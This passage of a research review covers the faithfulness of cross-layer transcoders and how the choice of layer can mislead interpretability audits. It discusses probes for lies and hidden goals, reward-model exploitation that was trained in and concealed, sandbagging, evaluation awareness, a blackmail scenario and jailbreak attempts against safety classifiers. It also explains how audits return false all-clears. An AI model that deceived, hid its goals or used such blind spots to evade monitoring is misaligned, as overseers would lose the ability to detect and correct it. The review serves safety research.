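| COCO | 43.1% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

The two kinds performed about equally, and both lost accuracy when errors could build up through the whole model. Replacing the MLPs only at the position that summarises the whole image hardly changed accuracy.

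They also ranked the layers by how much each contributed to the CLT's prediction of the last MLP's output. On ImageNet-100, dropping the top-ranked layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four contributions gave 80.6%. The researchers call this attribution faithful. But the test changes only the CLT's prediction of one MLP, so it shows which contributions that prediction depends on, not whether the original model computes its last layer's output from the same earlier features.

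Low reconstruction error at each layer doesn't guarantee a good replacement. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), small errors can compound over the layers and repeated steps of an image generator. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, an additional "bridging" loss trains the transcoders to work with the layers around them. Without this loss, reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's predictions changed more when transcoders replaced some of its layers.

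### Copenhagen and Denmark

The best-known example of a shortened path comes from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, latents at layer 1 replace the whole path.

One interpretation is that the CLT has removed duplicates. In many models, including this one, the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, so a signal of constant strength shrinks relative to the rest of the stream. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner, who described this growth in several families of models, suggested that it lets a model add new information without deleting the old. If so, a model has to keep amplifying "Copenhagen" to keep it readable. The seven latents would then all serve the same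 function, and a single latent would describe it better.

A chain of seven latents is also easy to break. If one layer's transcoder has no Copenhagen latent, the next latent seems to get its input from an error term, and the analyst can't trace the chain back any further.

The other interpretation is that the CLT has left out a real interaction between the concepts Copenhagen and Denmark. In the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and from then on the two groups reinforce each other. Each concept's strength therefore depends on the other's, so the interaction is more than amplification.

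An invented example shows how the difference would affect an experiment. The concept Copenhagen starts at strength 1 and the concept Denmark at 0. At each of three layers, each concept gains half of the other's current strength. A CLT can reproduce the result with one early Copenhagen latent that writes all the increases. An experimenter then removes Denmark after the first layer.

| | Final strength of Copenhagen | Final strength of Denmark |
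|---|---|---|
| No intervention, original or CLT | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| Denmark removed, original | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Denmark removed, CLT | 1.75 | 1.13 |

The CLT is accurate until someone intervenes. It then wrongly predicts that Copenhagen won't weaken, because it has no arrow from Denmark back to Copenhagen. Ameisen and colleagues say their CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that Copenhagen and Denmark influence each other in the original model. The per-layer graph doesn't prove that they do, because per-layer transcoders are also trained approximations.

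### Does the original respond as the graph predicts?

Some interventions have supported the graphs in specific detail. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but producing the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into this, because reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, while the same pattern would give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6.

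In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed each latent in the graphs in turn and measured how much the later latents changed in the original model. These changes agreed fairly well with the influence the graphs assigned, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Part of this agreement follows from how the graph is defined. Suppose latent A activates B, and B activates C. In the graph, A's direct effect on B is the amount that A's decoders write along the direction B reads. Changing what A writes, with attention frozen, therefore changes B by almost the amount the graph predicts, whatever mechanism the model really uses. Whether C then responds is the informative result. This point comes from the appendix on steering, which also explains why C's full response is hard to measure.

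The difficulty comes from the precaution against double counting, which stops the MLPs in the chosen range of layers from responding to a change in a latent. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, changing a latent at layer 3 can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5. A shorter range leaves out some of what the source latent writes.

The researchers often compensated with strong interventions, setting latents to negative multiples of their normal activation instead of zero. In one example, the model completes an invented acronym with "DAG". Reversing a latent that promotes outputs with A as the second letter had little effect, and the effect became clear only when they set the latent to minus five times its normal value. They also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect in their case studies. Such experiments can show that a latent pushes the output in the expected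 direction, but they hardly test the exact weights in the graph.

A third kind of test compares the two models' internal activations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their residual streams changed. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a squared error of about 0.4 relative to the size of the change. Two vectors of equal length that are 37 degrees apart would give about the same figures.

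The agreement between the replacement and the original model got worse with each layer. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that makes the stream longer also makes the next layer divide by a larger number, which dampens the change. The replacement keeps dividing by the old number, so it lacks this dampening.

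This test is also the most direct comparison of the two kinds of transcoder. Both were about equally accurate in direction. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. On average, CLTs did not do clearly worse than per-layer transcoders, which keep the steps separate. This is some evidence that CLTs don't often skip important steps, but averages over many changes could hide a serious error in a particular circuit, such as the one for Copenhagen.

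### Circuits that skip a step

To find out whether a CLT can skip a real step, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network whose steps they knew. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons,

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1), \end{aligned}$$

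and its second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Both kinds of transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer latents at all. Four of its first-layer latents each detected one of the four input combinations with a true answer, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final value.

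The difference between the network and the CLT appears when someone intervenes. If $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, then $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Removing $e$ between the layers lowers $i$ to 0 in the network, but $i$ stays at 1 in the CLT because the latent that produces it depends only on the original inputs.

The sparsity penalty encourages cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to take shortcuts. Extra decoder vectors on one feature add less to the penalty than separate features would, so a CLT can lower the penalty by merging duplicates of a feature that persists across layers. It can lower the penalty in the same way by skipping a step that the original model performs.

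In the comments on an earlier forum version of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output. This reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. The researchers replied that two methods can agree on every input, as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught at school do. They consider a circuit unfaithful if it shows the wrong method, even if its outputs are always right. For a safety audit, the difference might matter most when someone intervenes on the model or changes one of its parts.

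A lookup table is much less attractive for larger computations. Checking ten pairs of inputs this way would need 1,024 latents, one for every combination with a true answer, and 20 pairs would need over a million. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts may be impractical in such cases. They probably occur mainly where a few combinations are very common, as in text repeated in the training data.

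Their evidence from real language models is less direct. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence on the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in per-layer graphs it was spread evenly across layers. Skipped steps would produce this pattern, but so would the merging that CLTs are designed to do, since a CLT should represent a persistent feature once, at the layer where it first appears.

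A case study of the MIT software licence is more informative. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts "sell". The per-layer graph combines one group of latents that promote forms of "sell" with another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against the verb latents changed the prediction to "selling" and did much the same in an invented licence.

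Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT graph, which seemed to show simple memorisation based on the individual words. An analyst would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model uses general grammar here, depending on which dictionary they used. The steering results favour the per-layer account, because the original model responds to the verb direction. But the two dictionaries came from different developers, so the CLT may lack these latents because of its training rather than its design. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case.

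One suggested remedy is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to more layers incurs a larger penalty. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, but a cross-layer transcoder could still skip steps within those five layers.

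To check a particular circuit, Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between two layers in the original model, much as Google DeepMind did for the athlete lookup. If performance drops, the later layer could be performing a separate step or only amplifying the earlier layer's output. Lange and colleagues would count it as a separate step if the two layers write in orthogonal directions. This test is less conclusive than they suggest, because Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLPs often rewrite the same feature in a new direction.

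### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

Even a transcoder for a single layer can learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that takes the absolute value of each input, and made one vector, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear unusually often in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder learned a special latent for that vector, although the original layer treats it like any other. Memorising the vector lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of the three that the ordinary solution needs.

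The transcoder's outputs match the original layer's, but their derivatives differ. If the first input rises by 0.1, only the first output of the original layer rises. In the transcoder, a latent such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ that writes to all three outputs raises all of them. For these three places, the Jacobian, which is the matrix of all such derivatives, has ones only on the diagonal in the original layer and ones everywhere in the transcoder.

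Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which is 6 in this example. Computing whole Jacobians would be too expensive in a large model, but one can estimate the difference by comparing their effects on random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \big\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\,v \big\rVert^2 .$$

With this penalty, the special latent disappeared, although some others were still slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could lower the penalty without describing the model better, by using barely active latents with steep slopes. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable, because a neuron shared by several features adds small derivatives unrelated to the feature being studied.

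The same idea could detect the shortcut in Lange and colleagues' network. When $i$ is active, its derivative with respect to $e$ is 1 in the network but 0 in the CLT, which has no active latents in the second layer. Olah's experiment covered only a single layer, so it doesn't show how well such a penalty would work in a full CLT.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured this kind of agreement in real models. They treated each Jacobian as one long vector and took the cosine between the two. This cosine would be 0.58 for the three places in Olah's example, but it was only about 0.3 for a layer of Gemma 3 4B and its per-layer transcoder. Almost all of that came from latents that closely copy individual neurons, and the other latents alone reached about 0.05. A disagreement between a CLT graph and a per-layer graph therefore doesn't mean that the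 CLT graph is the wrong one.

They also kept only the strongest neurons and trained a linear correction for their output. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a larger reconstruction error. Without the correction, the neurons had a larger reconstruction error than transcoders and also preserved predictions less well, as in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison.

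Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two public CLTs. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly merged the computation of neurons in several layers might not closely resemble any one of them. A better test would be to remove the neurons whose computation the latent supposedly merges, one layer at a time, and compare the effect on later layers with what the CLT predicts.

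## How the choice of layer can mislead an audit

An audit of a language model is a search for knowledge, goals or behaviour that the model does not show in ordinary use. An auditor may want to know whether a model is lying about its work, has a goal it denies having, or still holds hazardous knowledge after training meant to remove it. The model's own answers to such questions aren't reliable, so auditors also examine its activations, often at a single layer.

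Suppose the contract feature, which was too faint for the SAE at layer 1, represents "this answer is a lie" instead. An auditor who reads only layer 1 may miss it and wrongly clear the model. An auditor who trains SAEs at all four layers reports the wrong location, because the SAEs first detect the feature at layer 2 even though it is faintly present at layer 1. If the auditor deletes the feature right after layer 2, a probe there reads zero. But if the layers build the feature jointly, layers 3 and 4 still add 0.4 and 0.1, which restores it to 0.5, half its normal strength.

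### Weak evidence at 16 layers

A false all-clear is also possible when every layer contains some evidence. Suppose an auditor trains a lie detector at each of 16 layers. At each layer, the average score is half a standard deviation higher on lies than on honest answers. The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the probability that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. For two bell curves whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart,

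$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 0.5$, the AUC is about 0.64, so any one layer looks like weak evidence.

Adding up the scores from $k$ layers multiplies the signal by $k$. How much the noise grows depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the layers' errors, and the combined separation is

$$d_k = d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}} .$$

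| Correlation of the noise | Separation with 16 layers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Combining weak detectors from 16 layers produces a good detector if their noise is independent. At a noise correlation of 0.8, the combination is hardly better than a single layer, and even a thousand layers would reach only about 0.65.

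Noise here means anything besides lying that changes the score, such as the topic or the length of the answer. In the residual stream, noise is strongly correlated across layers, because what layer 5 adds about the topic is still in the sum at layer 6. If all the detectors read along the same direction, and each layer adds independent noise with the same variance along it, the correlation between layers $j$ and $k$ (with $j<k$) is $\sqrt{j/k}$, which is 0.97 for layers 15 and 16 and 0.71 for layers 8 and 16.

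But the stream also adds up the signal. If each layer writes 0.5 of signal along with noise of standard deviation 1, the stream after layer 16 contains a signal of 8 and noise of standard deviation 4. A single reading there has an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 after layer 4. Adding readings from earlier layers doesn't improve the later result. In this case the auditor needs to read only one late layer. A late reading fails if the signal turns to another direction or a later layer erases it.

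Correlated noise can even help a detector that reads several layers jointly. Suppose layer 10 has the usual signal of 0.5, and layer 9 has no signal but shares noise with it at a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the layer-9 reading from the layer-10 reading removes much of the noise and raises the AUC from 0.64 to 0.72. Averaging separately trained detectors can't do this, because layer 9 alone has no signal for its detector to learn.

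### Accuracy by layer

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how well linear probes distinguish true from false statements at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models. The statements came in pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They applied the probes at the last token and used 100,000 labelled examples.

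| Model size | Layers | Best layer | Share of depth | AUC gained over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the probes performed close to chance, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.60. An auditor who probed only that layer would have concluded that the models hardly distinguish true statements from false ones. In every model, accuracy peaked before the last layer and then fell, so the last layer isn't a safe default either.

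For harmful requests, *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 76% accuracy in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. But the right depth for one property may be wrong for another. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for the layer where the average score of a probe rises most sharply. In Gemma 2 2B, this was layer 14 of 26 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. An auditor who settled on layer 14 after good results with truthfulness might underestimate how much the model represents about toxicity. (A sharp rise in the score isn't quite the same as high accuracy, because a score can also grow when the whole stream does.)

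Reusing a probe at another layer can also mislead an audit. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that a direction for self-harm from an early layer does not work at late layers, much like the contract feature, whose direction changed between layers.

In other cases the choice hardly matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared its chosen layer with the others for three concepts in three models, and the best layer's AUC was never more than 0.006 above that of the chosen layer. For one concept, two of the models were within 0.01 of their best result at every tested depth at least three eighths of the way up the network.

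### Probes that read many layers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic report the most direct comparison for harmful content in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and trained a linear probe on it to detect answers that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against this probe, and probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

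This is good evidence that one layer is not enough for that task, but it does not show that any harmful feature is spread over several layers. Different attacks may instead be easiest to detect at different depths, or the extra layers may help to cancel noise. Using all the layers adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

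The advantage depends on the number of labelled examples. Wu and Wei compared their single-layer probe with an all-layer probe of this design, again on true and false statements. With 32 labels, the single-layer probe had a higher AUC on every model, by as much as 0.28 on the largest. The all-layer probe first did better at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its AUC was 0.08 higher on the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. At 7B, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the single-layer probe has 3,584, which may be why the all-layer probe does so poorly with few examples. Auditors looking for a rare behaviour are likely to have few examples, so a single-layer probe may be the better choice for them.

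The two probes also differ in which tokens they use. The all-layer probe scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score, while the single-layer probe uses only the last token. In a separate test, Wu and Wei trained a single-layer probe that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, this raised the AUC by 0.046 on the 1.5B model and 0.040 on the 7B model. With that many labels, the all-layer probe did not yet outperform the last-token probe on either model. The test sets differed, but it seems extra tokens can help more than extra layers.

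The same problem affects the best evidence on deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, also pursues a hidden one. Every probe design used the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Two designs averaged the scores of six separate probes, and two combined the layers before giving a score.

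| Design | Layers | Tokens | AUC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Averaged | One | 0.89 |
| Small neural networks | Averaged | One | 0.94 |
| Two joint designs | Combined | Final question and answer | 0.98 |

Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks, while keeping the same layers and tokens, accounts for about half of the difference. The rest could come from combining the layers, the additional tokens or the more complex design. On the other large models, all four designs were within 0.05 of one another. The study therefore supports using flexible probes, but it doesn't measure how much an auditor loses by reading only one layer.

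### Picking the best layer

Many researchers train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it using the same examples that they use to measure its accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high, because that probe scored best partly by chance.

To estimate the size of this bias, suppose 32 layers all have a true AUC of 0.70, and the test set has 150 lies and 150 honest answers, which gives each measurement a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors at the layers were independent, the highest measured AUC would average about 0.76. In practice, the layers share the same examples and much of the same noise, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the highest measured AUC would average about 0.72.

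*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the bias from picking the best layer on a task unrelated to safety. It probed twelve layers per model, and the best layer beat a layer chosen on separate data by 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. The bias was small there, but it grows as test sets shrink. In an audit, an inflated score does harm mainly by making a negative result more reassuring than it should be.

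The remedy is to choose the layer using data separate from the evaluation set. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the best layer on its evaluation set, but describes this as the strongest signal that a probe can decode, not as a test of how to choose a layer. It suggests that practitioners choose the layer using a small separate set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on its training data, so the evaluation sets did not influence the choice.

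Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias but may still lead to the wrong layer if that data is too easy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that when many layers do almost equally well, the choice of best layer depends on how ties are broken and changes with the random seed. It therefore uses the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the highest.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows that validation can select layers at which probes mostly fail to detect lies. For two published deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5. The first probe, at layer 4, had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.65 on five tests (0.5 is chance). The second, at layer 5, scored between 0.29 and 0.51.

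Later layers helped only in part. When the researchers used role-play examples to choose the layers instead, they arrived at layers 22 and 36. The first probe then reached an AUC of 0.86 on one test but fell to 0.17 on another, and the second ranged from 0.96 to 0.00. An AUC of 0.00 means that the probe ranked every honest answer above every lie. Such a probe is picking up a strong signal of something that happened to accompany lying in its training data, and choosing a better layer can't correct for that.

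The best layer may also differ between kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared layers 20, 25 and 31 in preliminary experiments and then used layer 20 for ten deception datasets. Using one layer makes the datasets easier to compare, but when a probe fails on one of them, the results don't show whether a probe at another layer would have worked.

### Removing what an audit has found

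The layer where a probe is most accurate is often a poor place to remove what it detects. *Refit the Probe* deleted the probe's direction at each layer in turn on a bracket-matching task. In both models shown, the probe was most accurate at the last block, but deletion did the most damage at an earlier layer. Deletion at the last block had almost no effect, probably because the model had already used the information. In Henry's experiments with 17 concepts, the best layer for removal also differed from the best layer for detection, but it was usually later. An auditor therefore can't rely on a fixed rule and has to test removal at several depths. Even when removal seems to have no effect, later layers may have compensated for it, which is called self-repair.

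How the auditor checks the removal also matters. Palit and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to find the latents that raise a toxicity probe's score at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and the latents that promote the model's next token. The two groups partly overlap, so they deleted only latents that belonged to just one of the groups.

| Latents deleted | Toxicity score | Prompts where the next token changed |
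|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only those behind the probe's score | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only those behind the next token | 101.8 | 100% |

An auditor who judged the second deletion by the model's output would think it had worked, although the representation of toxicity was almost intact. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where deleting the latents behind the probe's score also changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts. CLT graphs can also leave out real steps, but here the researchers measured the effect of each deletion.

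In unlearning, developers train a finished model further so that it loses some hazardous knowledge, and they usually check the result by asking the model questions. In their November 2026 work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared base models with finetuned versions. Finetuning normally leaves each neuron in the same position, so an auditor can compare the same neuron before and after finetuning at every MLP layer, without first choosing a layer.

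Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and this may be because they acted on later layers than the ones that retrieve it. Suppose a model looks up a fact in layers 5 to 10, and unlearning adds a signal at layer 25 that cancels it. A probe at layer 30 finds nothing and the model answers wrongly, even though the fact is still present at layer 10. Another edit, or a cleverly worded prompt, might switch off the cancelling signal and bring the answer back.

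But knowledge can also be hidden without any difference in depth. Unlearning could leave a neuron's output vector unchanged and alter only the input weights that determine when it fires. The neuron could still write the fact but would no longer do so on the usual questions. Shone and Dunlap's finding fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence that unlearning appears to work because audits look at the wrong layer. Training a new probe for the missing fact at every layer of the unlearned model could separate the two. If the fact were readable at layer 10 but not at layer 30, a later layer would be hiding it. If no layer showed it but a little retraining restored it, the weights would still store the fact but the model wouldn't be using it. Comparing neurons would also miss any changes that unlearning made to the attention layers.

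### Natural language autoencoders

Some newer tools describe an activation in words, so the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train two copies of the model being studied. One generates a short description of a single activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and the finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance. Each autoencoder reads only one layer, which in most of the tests is about two thirds of the way through the model.

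The method has helped with real audits. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The team also used the autoencoders to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of the transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model's output never did.

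The same work contains the clearest example of how the choice of layer can change what an auditor sees. The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (models that score answers during training) and to hide this. For instance, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An auditor succeeds by finding out that the model knows it is exploiting these flaws.

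Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so the researchers trained an autoencoder there. On nine prompts, its descriptions mentioned reward models more often as training went on, and sometimes named the invented study where the model had learned about the flaws. Auditing agents with this tool could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Autoencoders trained at a point two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but never mentioned reward models.

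An auditor who could examine only the later layer would probably have found the symptoms and missed their explanation. The researchers knew where to look because someone had already located the feature, which isn't the case in an ordinary audit. They also gave agents an SAE trained at the same earlier layer, but it did not reliably help the agents, so depth wasn't the only thing that mattered.

When Claude Opus 4.6 writes a rhyming couplet, descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line suggest that it already plans to end the second on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and substituted it for the original, but the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the autoencoder was at the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. Using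 the wrong layer is one likely reason the edit failed on Opus, but the two models also differ in other ways. On Opus, adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the activation, instead of replacing it, worked about half the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list several limits of the method. The descriptions often contain false details, so auditors should look for themes that recur over many tokens. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so covering a long transcript is impractical. The method also describes the contents of a single activation, so it doesn't show how representations combine across layers.

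Reading a single layer can also miss things that are explicit in the model's text. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than a plain reading of the text did. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses that were thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers leave the reason open, and the suspicion might have been detectable at another layer.

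### Reading every layer with the J-lens

With the J-lens, an auditor can read every layer in turn instead of choosing one. This is useful when a thought is visible in only a few layers. In the silent arithmetic example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an auditor who read only a late layer could see the answer and miss the intermediate "nine".

Because of noise in early layers, the J-lens still doesn't cover the model's full depth. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the space it reveals as lying within a band of intermediate layers. The J-lens is also restricted to single-token concepts. No single token names a goal like "choose answers that the reward model overrates", so an auditor would have to infer it from related words such as "reward". An empty J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence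 that a model has no hidden goals, even if the auditor has checked every layer.

### False all-clears with other causes

An audit that reads several layers can still miss a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their joint probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. On five of the eight, the probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997. On a version trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the AUC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour, even though the probe read the same six layers. The researchers think the model may not have represented the goal until something in the conversation brought it up.

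Another version promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe detected its denials to those customers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the AUC fell to 0.75, and a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials caught only 2% of false ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model, in a sense, doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested the model only with free-customer prompts would have missed the goal at any of the six layers.

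None of these studies isolates layer-local analysis as the cause of a failed audit. The hidden-objective audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest, but it compares layers by counting what the descriptions mention and doesn't show that an auditor using the later layer would fail. A direct test would use a model with a known hidden goal and train the same tool separately at each layer and once on all layers together, keeping the tokens, training data and tool size the same. Auditors who didn't know the goal would then work with one version each, and the researchers could compare how often they found it.
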